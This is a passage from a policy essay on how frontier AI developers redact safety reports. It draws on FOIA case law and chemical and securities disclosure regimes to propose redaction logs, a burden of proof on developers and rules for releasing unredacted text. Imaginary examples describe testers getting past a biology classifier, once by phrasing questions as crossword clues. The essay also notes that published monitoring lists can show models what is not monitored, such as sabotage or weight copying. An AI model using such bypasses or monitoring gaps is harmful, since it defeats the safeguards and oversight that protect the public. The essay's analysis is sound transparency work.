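| Test materials | The number and format of questions, and who wrote them | The questions and answers |
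| Procedure | Whether safeguards were on, and how many attempts the model had | Prompts that drew out the most dangerous answers |
| Result | The score, the human comparison and the company's threshold | Transcripts of the model's answers |
| Safeguards | Whether testers got past them, and whether the company has fixed the problem | How testers got past them |

Bommasani and colleagues would add facts about outside evaluators, including how long they had with the model, how deep their access was and whether the company paid them. A security ground could almost never justify withholding these facts.

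Internal models raise harder questions, because reports about them describe the company's own defences. Charnock and colleagues think four disclosures carry little risk: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities broadly differ from those of its public ones, what safety measures it applies, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. They point out that OpenAI has already described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

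The item on monitored behaviours partly conflicts with their warning about exposing monitoring systems. A full list would reveal what the company does not monitor, both to readers and to models trained on the published report. The company could avoid this by naming broad categories, such as sabotage or attempts to copy weights, and leaving out the signals that trigger an alarm.

### The argument for caution

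A defender of broad security grounds can answer that publishing too much is worse than withholding too much, because a company can publish a withheld passage later but can never take back a published one. If the passage might contribute to a pandemic, even a very small chance of harm could outweigh the benefit to readers. Perlin accepts this reasoning for state secrets, where an enormous harm can make disclosure look too dangerous however unlikely the harm is.

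But this reasoning would justify withholding almost anything about a dangerous model. Perlin mentions that some scholars therefore favour disregarding harms below a minimum probability, and the harm pathway test could do this by requiring that the harm be reasonably likely. Secrecy can also contribute to an irreversible mistake. If a company hides that its safeguards failed, customers and officials may allow continued use of a model they would otherwise have restricted. Because the danger of secrecy comes mostly from hiding results and the danger of publication mostly from revealing methods, a clause can guard against both dangers by treating results and methods differently.

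Defenders of secrecy also argue that outsiders cannot see the threat. A judge who reads a redacted paragraph may not know that an extremist group has been looking for that information. One federal appeals court has said that judges should not decide whether an isolated fact is sensitive, because they cannot see how it fits with other information. This is a strong reason to involve people who know the threat, but developers usually lack access to the intelligence too, so it is a poor reason to leave the decision to them.

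Caution justifies letting a company withhold a doubtful passage while a qualified person reviews it. For a suspected biological hazard, the reviewer might be a government biosecurity specialist, who would decide whether the passage could appear in the public report. The public would sometimes wait weeks for a paragraph that turned out to be harmless. That delay is acceptable if the company has already published the score and its decision, but much harder to justify if it has withheld those too.

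## Placing the burden of proof and requiring reasons

A narrow definition of a trade secret or security risk restrains a developer only if someone has to show that a redacted passage meets it. The burden of proof determines who has to show this. It matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side with the burden then loses, and only the company that made a redaction has full evidence about it.

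Under FOIA, the agency bears the burden of proof and the judge decides the question afresh. Both rules date from the original Act, but they achieved little at first because Congress had not made clear what an agency needed to prove or what would count as proof.

### From a classification stamp to a reason

The gap became obvious in the Supreme Court's *EPA v. Mink* (1973). In July 1971 a Washington newspaper reported that President Nixon had received conflicting advice about an underground nuclear test in Alaska. Congresswoman Patsy Mink asked to see the advice, and when the administration refused, she and 32 colleagues sued. Officials had classified most of the documents, and the government conceded that they had marked one letter Top Secret only because they meant to attach it to a classified report.

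An appeals court told the trial judge to read the classified documents in private and separate out anything that was not secret. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Exemption 1, as then worded, covered any document that officials had classified under a presidential order, so judges could not examine whether the classification was sound. The government met its burden with an under secretary of state's sworn statement that six documents were classified this way.

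A drafter could repeat this mistake by letting a developer redact whatever it "determines" or "believes" to be a trade secret. The developer would then have to prove only that it held the belief.

Congress responded to *Mink* in 1974 by limiting Exemption 1 to information that is in fact properly classified and letting judges read disputed records in private, including classified ones. The Justice Department's *Summary of Principal Changes in Freedom of Information Act* also lists lawyers' fees for requesters who win and disciplinary proceedings for arbitrary refusals.

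President Gerald Ford objected to the burden of proof in particular. A White House paper in the Ford Library quotes his complaint that the bill could expose military secrets because of "a judicially perceived failure to satisfy a burden of proof". The bill's negotiators kept the wording, but in the accompanying report they urged courts to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about classified records. Ford vetoed the bill anyway, and Congress overrode the veto. Courts adopted the phrase "substantial weight", which helps explain why they defer to agencies on security. Language in an accompanying report can weaken the burden that a statute imposes, which is another reason for an AI law to rule out such deference in its text.

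### Why a requester needs an index

In *Mink*, nobody disputed the documents' classification. Usually the two sides disagree about what a document contains, and only one of them has read it. The D.C. Circuit addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973).

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the Civil Service Commission for its reports evaluating how agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, citing three exemptions. Its only evidence about the contents was an official's sworn opinion that the reports were exempt, and the trial judge accepted it without giving reasons.

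The D.C. Circuit began by observing that lawsuits normally work because each side knows enough to challenge the other's account of the facts. Vaughn, who had requested the reports, could not say whether the official had described them accurately because he had not seen them. He could argue only that reports about management were unlikely to consist of personal details.

A judge can read the records in private, but must then look for weaknesses in the government's case without help from an opposing party, possibly across hundreds of pages. The court concluded that this had in practice moved the burden from the agency to the judge. It also thought agencies had good reason to let this continue, because they gained nothing by disclosing records and risked little by refusing, and the more material they claimed was exempt, the harder it was for a court to check their claims.

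The court therefore stopped accepting general claims. An agency would have to justify withholding in relatively specific detail, divide a long document into manageable parts, and provide an index linking each part to the reason for withholding it. The court called it "preposterous" that all the information in Vaughn's reports could be equally exempt on all three grounds, and with an index the Commission would have to match each ground to a passage. The two sides could then set aside the passages they agreed on, leaving the judge fewer to review. If too much remained, the judge could appoint an expert to examine the records.

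The court did not expect an index to reveal secrets, because an agency can usually describe a passage without repeating its contents. It hoped that the extra work would persuade agencies to withhold less. This is also a good reason to require a redaction log from AI developers. Under the present clause, an additional redaction takes a developer almost no effort. If developers had to write a paragraph defending each redaction, they would probably drop the weakest ones.

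### How the duty to explain weakened

A court can rule for an agency without reading the records if the agency's sworn statement is reasonably specific, no evidence contradicts it and nothing suggests bad faith. Requesters seldom have contrary evidence, so a case may depend on whether the statement looks specific enough. Agencies therefore looked for ways to pass that test with less work.

*King v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Cir. 1987) concerned the FBI's 1,665-page file on Carol King, a civil rights lawyer whom it had watched from 1941 until her death in 1952. Her daughter-in-law, Cynthia King, was writing her biography. An FBI agent told the court that the bureau's format for explaining its deletions was "a vast improvement over previous formats". The FBI had marked each deletion with a four-character code that referred to a catalogue of standard explanations, instead of describing each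 one individually.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the classified material. The catalogue's descriptions were too broad to show what the FBI had removed, and it listed many possible harms for each type of information without identifying which ones applied. The court also faulted the trial judge for accepting, without a real explanation, that documents at least 35 years old were as sensitive as ever. But it accepted a similar code for deletions that protected privacy and confidential sources. A reader can learn nearly everything needed to judge the claim from the label "name of an informant", while "intelligence source or method" is too broad to be useful.

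The Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* called the ruling a "stern reminder" to be specific. Some agencies still use codes, according to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*. Courts also let agencies justify only a sample of what they withhold. One court allowed a sample from 23,726 pages, the Justice Department reports. In the D.C. Circuit's *Bonner v. Department of State* (1991), the requester chose 63 of 1,033 partly redacted documents, and the department had to justify the redactions in those. Letting the requester choose is a sensible safeguard, because an agency that picks its own sample can pick its strongest claims.

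All these rules apply only after somebody sues, and few people do. Foster (2026), in *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, reports that federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests in the 2024 fiscal year, while requesters filed 889 lawsuits in calendar year 2024, or roughly one for every 1,700 requests. The ratio exaggerates the problem, since many requesters get what they asked for, but an agency can still expect most of its refusals to go unchallenged in court.

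FOIA requires an agency to give its "reasons" as soon as it refuses a request. Foster, a lawyer at the Department of War writing in a personal capacity, argues that agencies routinely meet this duty with boilerplate. Foster does not count how often this happens and accepts that many agencies explain themselves well. But Foster's account of agencies' incentives is convincing. Leaders judge their agencies on the main mission, and FOIA work takes staff away from it. A vague reason also leaves an agency free to choose a better one if the requester sues.

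Courts can do little about an agency's poor explanation before a lawsuit, and little more during one. A judge who decides afresh whether an exemption applies need not assess the original letter, and the requester will usually get an index of the withheld records during the case. FOIA lets judges order agencies to release records, but probably not to write better letters in future. Requesters have also challenged FOIA decisions as "arbitrary and capricious" under general administrative law, but courts have held that FOIA's own remedy displaces that claim.

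FOIA's wording contributes to the problem. Foster argues that a "reason" must, by its ordinary meaning, be a sufficient one. But Congress has required "specific reasons" in at least seven other provisions, which lets agencies argue that "reasons" in FOIA requires less. An AI law can avoid this argument by requiring "specific reasons".

The explanation need not be long. Foster imagines a request for a contractor's project records. A letter that merely calls the records confidential commercial information under Exemption 4 gives the requester nothing to contest. A better letter would give reasons the requester could contest, explaining that the agency is withholding three documents listing the contractor's suppliers and subcontractors, that the contractor has never published them, and that the agency promised to keep them confidential.

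### The foreseeable harm test

An agency can explain well why an exemption covers a record even when releasing the record would do no harm, which is why Congress added the foreseeable harm test to the Freedom of Information Act in 2016. Legislators were especially worried that agencies were overusing Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations.

In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit made the test demanding. News organisations had requested records about FBI agents posing as journalists. The FBI defended withholding deliberative records mainly with two general paragraphs, in which it predicted that employees would speak less candidly if they feared publication. The court noticed that the FBI had given almost the same explanation in a 2008 case, eight years before Congress added the test.

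The D.C. Circuit held that an agency must explain concretely how disclosing the particular information it is withholding "would", not merely "could", damage its deliberations. Fear of embarrassment does not count. An agency may group similar records, but it must show the harm separately for each group. As an example of a good explanation, the court cited an earlier case in which the government spent several pages justifying redactions to a four-page set of records.

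Because of the test, the government could not withhold the draft of an internal watchdog's report without evidence of harm, even though the court agreed that Exemption 5 covered it. The court let the FBI withhold two sets of emails about undercover tactics because it thought the harm was obvious from their subject and timing. In doing so, it supplied some of the reasoning that the FBI's paragraphs lacked.

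The victory did not last, because in June 2022 the trial judge found the government's declarations of harm sufficient and ruled in its favour, according to the Justice Department's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022). Under a harm test, an institution may have to explain why it is withholding information without having to release any of it. That explanation still helps readers of an AI safety report, who at least learn what kind of information is missing and why.

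Later rulings suggest that an AI law should settle two details. Three weeks after the appeals court's decision, a trial court accepted a category-by-category showing of harm for records of the Mueller investigation (Blutstein, 2021, *Court opinions issued July 23, 2021*). The law should therefore define when redactions are similar enough to share an explanation. Another trial court had held that the harm test did not apply to Exemption 7(E), which covers law enforcement techniques (Blutstein, 2021, *Court opinion issued July 12, 2021*). If legislators want a harm test to cover every ground for redaction, they should state that in the law.

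### A justification that nobody has to accept

The three state AI laws require a developer to describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, but they do not name anyone whom the justification must persuade. FOIA's rules depend on a judge who can find an agency's explanation inadequate and order the agency to release the record. Under the state laws, a developer publishes its explanation on its own website alongside the redacted document, and the redaction stands even if readers find the explanation unconvincing.

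Hattingh noticed that the bills preceding the laws set no standard for a sufficient justification. Without a way to test a claim, the law treats redactions as presumptively valid. The enacted clause has the same weakness. A developer might well comply by writing "We removed commercially sensitive evaluation details to protect trade secrets," because that sentence describes the character of the redaction and offers a justification.

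To fill the gap, Hattingh suggests that a developer send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would assess them against the legal standard. Before rejecting a claim, the attorney general would have to hear from the developer and consider other ways to inform the public. The developer would then publish a revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already require companies to defend secrecy claims in a comparable way, and allow members of the public to petition to have a claim challenged.

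### Who must prove what

The developer should bear the burden of justifying a redaction, because it has the passage, knows why it removed it and benefits from the removal. Companies can fairly object that a state seeking a fine normally has to prove a violation. A statute can respect both principles by requiring the developer to justify a redaction to keep it, and the state to prove a violation to collect a penalty. A company that made an honest but weak claim would then have to publish the passage but would not be fined.

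The law should also specify how convincing the proof must be.

| Standard | What the developer must show | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith belief | It sincerely thought the ground applied | Nearly every redaction survives |
| Plausible explanation | Its reasons are logical on their face | Weak claims survive if the company words them well |
| More likely than not | Evidence makes it probable that the ground applies | Close cases depend on the evidence |
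| Clear and convincing evidence | The ground very probably applies | Some genuine secrets become public |

"More likely than not" is the best general standard. It requires evidence rather than just a plausible story, and a developer that thought about a redaction before making it should have that evidence. California holds companies accused of punishing whistleblowers to the higher "clear and convincing" standard, but a mistaken ruling in those cases is easier to reverse than the publication of a method for defeating a safeguard.

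The choice between requiring that publication "would" cause harm and requiring only that it "could" needs more care in an AI law than in FOIA. "Could" is too weak, since almost any technical detail could help somebody do harm. But no developer can prove that publishing a passage would lead to an attack with a biological weapon, and a law that required such proof would force developers to publish the most dangerous material. The law should instead require the developer to show that the passage would help an attacker and that serious harm could reasonably follow. For a trade secret, the developer should have to show that publication would cause substantial competitive harm.

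A named official then has to decide whether the developer has met the standard. FOIA's history suggests that this official should have power over the explanation as well as the redaction. The official should be able to reject a boilerplate log entry and demand a proper one within a short deadline, without first showing that the passage is not exempt. Requesters under FOIA have no such remedy before they sue. The statute should also require the developer to publish the passage if it fails to justify the redaction. In any court case, the judge should decide the matter afresh, with the burden still on the developer.

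Developers should not be able to give a new reason for withholding information each time a challenge defeats the last one. In FOIA cases, the government generally must raise all its exemptions in the original trial court proceedings. An AI law could likewise limit a developer to the grounds recorded in its log. It should make an exception for new evidence that publication would endanger people, because the public should not be put at risk by a company's mistake on a form.

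### A model redaction log

In *King*, the D.C. Circuit required an agency withholding a classified passage to identify the document and the passage's location, name the exemption, describe the passage as fully as it safely can, explain why it belongs in a category that the government may classify, and explain how disclosure would cause the harm that justifies classification. FOIA itself also requires agencies to name the people responsible for a refusal and try to estimate how much they are withholding. A redaction log for frontier AI reports needs all of this information, plus a date for reviewing the redaction and a note of what the developer has published about the same subject.

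The entries below concern an imaginary report in which testers got past a classifier meant to block dangerous biology questions.

| Field | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Transparency report, section 4.2, after the second paragraph | Section 4 |
| Amount removed | Two paragraphs, 210 words | Various passages |
| Ground | Public safety | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
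| What the passage contains | Two ways of wording a request that got past the biology classifier | Sensitive evaluation information |
| Why the ground applies | Both methods still work on the public model, and we have found no published description of either | The information is confidential |
| Harm from publication | A user with some laboratory training would be able to copy the wording and get instructions that the model normally refuses to give | Disclosure could compromise safety and our competitive position |
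| What we have published instead | That testers got past the classifier in 2 of 40 attempts, and our decision to restrict access until we fix it | None |
| Person responsible | Head of biosecurity | The company |
| Next review | When we fix the classifier, or in 90 days if sooner | None |

A reader of the adequate entry can ask whether two successes in 40 attempts justified releasing the model, and an official can ask a biologist whether the methods are really new. The inadequate entry gives them nothing to investigate. It claims four grounds for an unknown number of passages, much as the Commission did with Vaughn's reports. Its statement of harm would also fail in a FOIA case. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a court rejecting a border agency's claim that disclosure would "undermine the attorney-client privilege", because the agency had explained almost nothing.

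Some details in the adequate entry may be too risky to publish. Confirming that a bypass still works, for instance, could encourage people to look for it. The developer should write a full log for the responsible official and publish a version with only the dangerous details removed. The current laws let the developer decide how much explanation is safe, but under this arrangement the official could compare the two logs and object if the public one omits too much.

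Developers should be able to use one entry for several redactions when the same description and harm apply to each. A single entry could cover 300 questions from one virology test, just as one code could cover the names of informants in *King*. It could not also cover the model's score on the test, because publishing a score carries a different and usually much smaller risk.

Companies may object that recording their reasons takes too much work. Foster answers the same objection from agencies by pointing out that most of the work is deciding whether to withhold something, and that writing down the reasons takes little longer. This argument is even stronger for frontier developers, which publish a few reports a year on subjects they know well rather than process thousands of outside requests. If a company finds the log hard to write, it may not have had a clear reason for the redaction.

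A more serious problem is that a log covers only what a developer wrote and then removed, which gives developers more incentive to leave out worrying results. The law could counter this by requiring developers to log each evaluation of catastrophic risk whose result the report omits, and to justify the omission as they would a redaction.

New York's office may be able to adopt much of this by rule, since its rulemaking power arguably lets it specify which fields a log must include and declare that boilerplate does not comply. Changing the burden of proof in court is a larger step, which the legislature would do better to take by statute.

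## Requiring release of everything around the secret

A developer can prove that a passage contains a real secret and still remove far too much of the text around it. It might cut a sentence, a page or a whole chapter because of one dangerous phrase, and none of the three state AI laws expressly limits how much it can cut. Congress added such a limit to FOIA in 1974, requiring agencies to provide "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record after deleting the exempt parts. Before then, according to the Department of Justice's *The "Reasonable Segregation" Obligation* (1993), agencies sometimes made one decision for a whole document, so a few exempt paragraphs could keep a long report secret.

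### How courts apply the rule

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Mead Data Central, Inc. v. United States Department of the Air Force* (1977). Mead Data asked for records about a computerised legal research system. The Air Force withheld seven documents, less than 30 pages in all, about its negotiations to license material from West Publishing. An official swore, without giving reasons, that the Air Force could not reasonably separate any factual portions from the rest of the documents. The trial judge read the documents and agreed.

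The appeals court disagreed. Some of the text recorded offers that the Air Force and West had made to each other, which West already knew about. The court held that an agency must release non-exempt text unless it is "inextricably intertwined" with exempt text. An agency that claims it cannot separate the two must explain why, state what proportion of the document is non-exempt, and describe how the non-exempt text is spread through the document.

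The court said, for example, that if only 10% of a document is non-exempt and that material is scattered line by line, a judge might accept that separating it would cost a lot and produce a meaningless set of words. If much of the document is non-exempt and falls into logical groups, the agency needs strong proof to justify withholding it. A judge may decline to order the release of disjointed words with "minimal or no information content", but may not let an agency withhold information because it seems of little value to the requester.

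Judges must consider whether the secret can be separated from the rest of the record, even if nobody asks them to. In the D.C. Circuit's *Trans-Pacific Policing Agreement v. United States Customs Service* (1999), an association of ocean carriers wanted to catch exporters who misdescribed cargo to get cheaper freight rates. It asked for the tariff codes that importers had declared for 68 shipments. Each code has ten digits, and each digit describes the goods more specifically. More than 1,900 codes cover ready-made garments alone. The trial judge let Customs withhold the codes because competitors could use them to work out an importer's costs and profit margin.

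On appeal, the carriers said that four or six digits would be enough. They had never told the trial judge this, but the appeals court held that the judge should have considered partial release. It sent the case back to determine whether releasing the shortened codes would still harm importers.

### Why the presumption of compliance blunts the rule

In *Sussman v. United States Marshals Service* (2007), the D.C. Circuit repeated that judges must make specific findings on separation, but it also presumed that agencies have released everything they reasonably can. An agency doesn't have to prove that it could release nothing more until the requester overcomes this presumption with evidence that the agency held back too much. Michael Sussman had asked for records about himself, and the Marshals Service redacted 477 pages and withheld another 47 entirely. The court admitted that the amount of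 evidence required "is not clear" but ruled that Sussman had not produced enough even under the easier of two possible standards.

This presumption undoes much of *Mead Data*. In that 1977 case, the court demanded explanations from agencies because it recognised that a requester is "helpless" to dispute an agency's claim about pages the requester has never seen. The presumption requires the same requester to find evidence about those pages. An official's sworn statement can then settle the matter. In one case summarised by the Justice Department, the court accepted a customs official's statement about reviewing a document "line-by-line". A judge applied the presumption to the CIA as recently as February 2026 (Mulvey, 2026, *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026*).

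Requesters sometimes overcome the presumption. The Department of Justice's *Government Accountability Oversight v. SEC* (2025) summarises a case in which the judge relied on it for records about a climate rule. But the judge thought a reasonable person would probably doubt that the agency had complied for index entries that referred only to "various rulemakings".

Appeals judges have also begun to require more from the sworn statements. In the D.C. Circuit's *Leopold v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), a journalist and BuzzFeed sought an independent monitor's report on HSBC's controls against money laundering. The Department argued that an exemption for bank supervision covered the whole report. The court held that this was not enough, because the 2016 foreseeable harm test also requires an agency to release any exempt text whose disclosure would do no harm.

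In *Rudometkin v. United States of America* (2025), the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning to records about the appointment of a military judge. An official had reviewed the records line by line and separated the exempt text from the rest. The court restated the presumption but ruled against the government on this point because the official had not considered whether some of the exempt text could be released without harm.

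An AI law should copy this two-step review. The developer would first release everything not covered by its ground for withholding, then any covered material it could publish without causing the harm that ground is meant to prevent. The law should also say that developers get no presumption of compliance. Courts presume that public officials do their duty, but that presumption should not extend to a company redacting a report on its own product.

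The phrase "inextricably intertwined" needs adapting too, because a developer writes the text it redacts. It could put a test score and a dangerous prompt in the same sentence and then claim that nobody can separate them. If the developer could reasonably have written the passage so that the harmless part stood alone, the law should require it to rewrite the passage that way.

Even with a fixed text, how much gets released depends a lot on how hard the redactor tries. The Justice Department's 1993 guidance describes a request for two manuals on enforcing obscenity laws. The FBI released most of its manual, while the Department's Criminal Division withheld "vast sections" of its own without explaining why it could not release parts of them.

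### One paragraph redacted three ways

The following paragraph comes from an imaginary model report. Its content is harmless, but suppose two details are dangerous: which question the model helped with most and how testers got past the classifier.

> We gave 40 volunteers without laboratory training a written test on growing a virus. Those who used the model scored 61%, compared with 34% for those who used only the internet. The gap was widest on the question about storing samples, where the model supplied a step missing from most textbooks. Our threshold for extra safeguards is a gap of 25 points, so we switched on the biology classifier before release. Testers then got past the classifier in 3 of 50 attempts by writing their questions as crossword clues, and we judged the remaining risk acceptable.

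The 96-word paragraph contains about ten facts that bear on the risk: the design of the test, the two scores, the model's ability to supply a step that most textbooks lack, the question on which it did so, the threshold, the decision to switch on the classifier, how often testers got past it, how they did it, and the company's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

| What the company removes | Original words left | Facts left | What a reader would conclude |
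|---|---|---|---|
| The whole paragraph | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| The two sentences that contain a dangerous detail | 51 | 5 | The model crossed the threshold, and the company dealt with it |
| The two dangerous phrases | 88 | 8, plus the other two in general terms | The model crossed the threshold, the safeguard sometimes fails, and the company accepted that |

In the last version, the company replaces "storing samples" with "[one stage of the laboratory work]" and "writing their questions as crossword clues" with "[a way of rewording questions that needs no technical skill]". These substitutes add 16 words, so the redacted paragraph is slightly longer than the original.

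Cutting by sentence leaves more than half the words, but it removes every sign that the safeguard can fail and keeps the statement that the company switched it on. A reader would be more reassured than if the company had published nothing. Anyone reviewing a redaction should therefore check which facts it removes as well as how many words.

The wording of the substitute matters too. "[A method]" would be accurate but would leave out that an unskilled person could use it, which is probably what readers most need to know. If hardly anyone had thought of rewording questions, the company could omit the word "rewording" and still disclose that the method takes no skill.

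### What fracking reports show about format

How easily a secret can be separated from the rest of a report also depends on how the law organises the report. Fracking companies pump fluid into underground rock to extract oil and gas, and many states rely on an online registry, FracFocus, to disclose the chemicals in the fluid. Companies can withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret. A task force of the Department of Energy (2014) found that companies had claimed at least one trade secret for a large fraction of the wells in the registry, and it favoured full disclosure with few exceptions, if any.

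If a company lists each chemical under the product that contains it, a rival can see much of that product's recipe. Under an alternative called the systems approach, the company lists all the chemicals together without linking them to products. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi explain in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* that this protects companies from competitors who might reverse-engineer their formulas.

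According to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, a 2016 study by Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding rates dropped by more than 75% when companies listed chemicals separately from products. The study found a withholding rate of 16.5% on forms filed between 2013 and April 2015, compared with 11% in an earlier federal analysis.

That is a large difference, but the format may not explain all of it, since the companies that used it may have been more willing to disclose anyway. And although the systems approach was widely encouraged from 2016, Underhill et al. (2024), who studied trade secret claims from 2014 through 2022, still describe withheld chemical identities as a major gap in the data. A good format removes one reason for withholding, but the law still has to limit trade secret claims.

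A drawback of the format is that readers can no longer tell which product a chemical came from. Konschnik and Dayalu recommended that states keep the power to request product-specific lists.

A frontier developer could use a similar format to disclose its training methods without revealing the full method to rivals. It might list in alphabetical order the techniques it used to make a model refuse dangerous requests, without saying how it combined them or how much each contributed.

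The same approach would work badly for attack methods. If a report listed twelve ways that testers tried to get past a classifier and said that two had worked, without saying which, anyone with access to the model could try all twelve. A developer also should not remove the connections between facts that readers need to compare. If a report listed test scores and thresholds with no way to match them, readers could not tell whether the model had crossed a threshold.

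### Fields, ranges and summaries

The Illinois General Assembly has already required part of a better format. Every transparency report must cover seven basic items, so readers can easily see when one is missing. The law has no such list for risk summaries. It requires them to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a machine-readable file can still consist of one vague paragraph.

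A drafter could require separate fields for each assessment: the risk tested, the version of the model, whether safeguards were on, the result, the company's threshold, whether the model crossed it, and what the company decided. A developer with good grounds to withhold one field would still have to fill in the rest. Developers would also find it harder to write vaguely instead of redacting, since "within acceptable limits" does not answer whether the model crossed the threshold. Companies might fill in the form and write nothing else, so the law should also keep the written summary.

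Ranges help when only the exact figure is sensitive. The carriers in *Trans-Pacific* could work with the first few digits of a code, and readers of a safety report can often manage with rough numbers. A company that uses 17% of its computing power for internal models could publish "10% to 25%", which would reveal less to rivals about its research plans but still show that internal use is substantial.

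The regulator should set the ranges in advance, and no range should straddle a threshold. In the imaginary report, the gap between the two groups was 27 points and the threshold was 25. A range of 25 to 35 points would be acceptable, but 20 to 30 points would hide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

When information does not fit in a field or a range, the developer can publish a summary instead of leaving a blank. The D.C. Circuit's *Hettena v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2025) shows how a finding can be separated from the evidence behind it. A journalist requested an internal CIA report on a prisoner who died during interrogation at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The CIA redacted the findings on whether its officers had obstructed the investigation. After reading the full report, the judges said the agency could presumably disclose whether obstruction had occurred without identifying the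 people or evidence involved. They gave the CIA another chance to justify the redactions and did not order release.

FOIA does not require an agency to write a replacement for the text it deletes. An AI law can require developers to write one. The evaluator METR has asked for summaries of redacted text. A clause might read: "In place of any withheld passage, the developer shall publish the most specific accurate statement that would not cause the harm it cites as grounds for withholding." An auditor or official with the original could check that the statement is accurate and not needlessly vague.

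### When fragments mislead or reveal too much

Companies can object that readers will misunderstand a redacted report. HSBC's monitor raised this concern about the money-laundering report. The monitor accepted that a redacted version could be produced without harming the monitor's work, but said it would lack "critical context". In *Leopold*, the D.C. Circuit replied that the exemption did not protect against a loss of context. The journalists still did not get the report, because the trial judge read a redacted version in private and concluded that releasing any part of it would foreseeably cause harm (*Leopold v. Department of Justice*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

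The public had nevertheless learned some of the monitor's findings years earlier, because the judge who approved HSBC's agreement with prosecutors had ordered the Justice Department to file quarterly updates. In its April 2015 update, the department said that the bank's progress on corporate culture and compliance technology had been too slow. It also said that some senior managers had pushed back against critical auditors, which made a final audit report more favourable than it would otherwise have been. Readers probably learn more from a few clear paragraphs like these than from scattered sentences of a report over a thousand pages long.

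A developer can make up for missing context more easily than an agency can, because the developer can add text. If a sentence left after redaction makes its model look more dangerous than it is, the developer can explain why the sentence is misleading. The law should treat a misleading fragment as a reason to add an explanation, never as a reason to cut more. It should also prohibit redactions that leave a falsely reassuring account, as cutting whole sentences did in the example. The existing bans on misleading statements might not cover such redactions because of their good-faith exception.

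A more serious objection is that readers may be able to work out a secret from the text around it, which is a small-scale version of the mosaic theory. If a report gives the average of five test scores and four of the individual scores, anyone can calculate the fifth. Ranges can also leak information if a company changes them. If it reports an unchanged figure as "20 to 30" one year and "28 to 40" the next, readers know that the figure lies between 28 and 30. Fixed ranges prevent this. The length of a redaction can also help someone guess a name or a short phrase, so for very small cuts the public log could say "fewer than ten words" instead of giving an exact count.

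Before publishing a redacted report, a developer can test whether readers could work out what was removed by asking an expert who has not seen the original, or a language model, to fill in the missing words. If the surrounding text reveals the answer, the developer should use a more general substitute or cut slightly more. If the expert can supply the answer without reading the report, the detail was probably not much of a secret, and the developer should consider publishing it.

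## Choosing who checks the claims, when, and how long they last

A redaction log and a duty to publish everything except the secret achieve little if nobody compares the redacted report with the original. Illinois will require an auditor to do this once a year from 2028, while California and New York don't assign anyone to do it. Some older disclosure laws that leave redaction to companies require an official to approve each redaction before publication. Under others, an official checks a sample or waits for a complaint. Published figures from several of these regimes show how many claims fail when checked.

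### When a claim stands unless someone objects

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires companies to notify the EPA before they start making a new chemical. Until 2016, a company could usually keep information in such a notice secret just by marking it confidential. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of these notices contained some information marked confidential. The EPA thought some of these confidentiality claims were unwarranted but lacked the staff to investigate. It challenged about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

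A company that drops a claim as soon as someone questions it probably had a weak case. But the withdrawals do not show that most claims were bad, because the EPA picked ones it already suspected, mainly about health and safety studies. Under the old rules, a company lost nothing by making a weak claim. The state AI laws create much the same incentive, since nobody has to test a developer's justification.

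### Reasons at filing and a penalty for frivolous claims

Congress took a stricter approach in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) of 1986, which makes industrial sites report the hazardous chemicals they store and release. A company may withhold only a chemical's specific identity, and must name its general class instead. According to EPA's *Chapter 6. EPCRA Section 322* (2022), the company has to show that it has kept the identity secret, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not easily discover the chemical by reverse engineering. It sends the EPA these reasons and the unredacted text along with its report. It must repeat this every year, even if nothing has changed, and it faces a penalty if the EPA rejects the claim and finds it frivolous.

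Companies make few trade secret claims under these rules. For reporting years 2018 to 2020, EPA's *Trade Secret Claims for Community Right-to-Know and Emergency Planning (Renewal)* counts 6, 6 and 13 claims in toxic release reports, and between 263 and 295 a year in inventories of stored chemicals.

The narrow ground probably explains much of the difference from TSCA that one might otherwise credit to the paperwork and the penalty. Under TSCA, a notice about a new chemical can reveal a product before its launch, and a company could mark almost any part of the notice confidential. EPCRA lets a company hide one fact, in a report that reveals little about how it makes its products. The paperwork is also light. The EPA assumes that a claim takes 9.5 hours and costs $583 to prepare, and the companies it asked reported between nine minutes and four hours per chemical.

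The penalty can't be much of a threat either, because the EPA hardly ever reviews a claim. It had not started reviewing any inventory claims and had done no complex reviews of toxic-release claims in the previous three years. Anyone may petition the agency to disclose a withheld chemical, but it has received only two petitions, in 1989 and 1990, covering a total of 11 claims.

A right to petition might work better for frontier AI, where many experts read a handful of reports. With a good redaction log, those readers would know what to ask for. But the EPA allows itself nine months to decide a petition, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. Petitions could alert officials to redactions they missed, but they are a poor substitute for routine checks.

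### What changed when companies stopped needing approval

The closest precedent for the self-executing redactions in the AI laws comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Listed companies must publish their important contracts, and until 2019 they needed the SEC's permission to redact them. Troutman's *SEC Adopts New Rules and Procedures for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* explains that since April 2, 2019, companies have been able to redact information without permission if it is not material to investors and publishing it would cause competitive harm. The SEC can still examine the redactions later.

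Redactions became 23% more frequent after the change, according to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), a summary of research by Hayoung Yoon, Anne Thompson and Oktay Urcan. The companies most likely to start redacting were profitable, spent heavily on research and filed many contracts.

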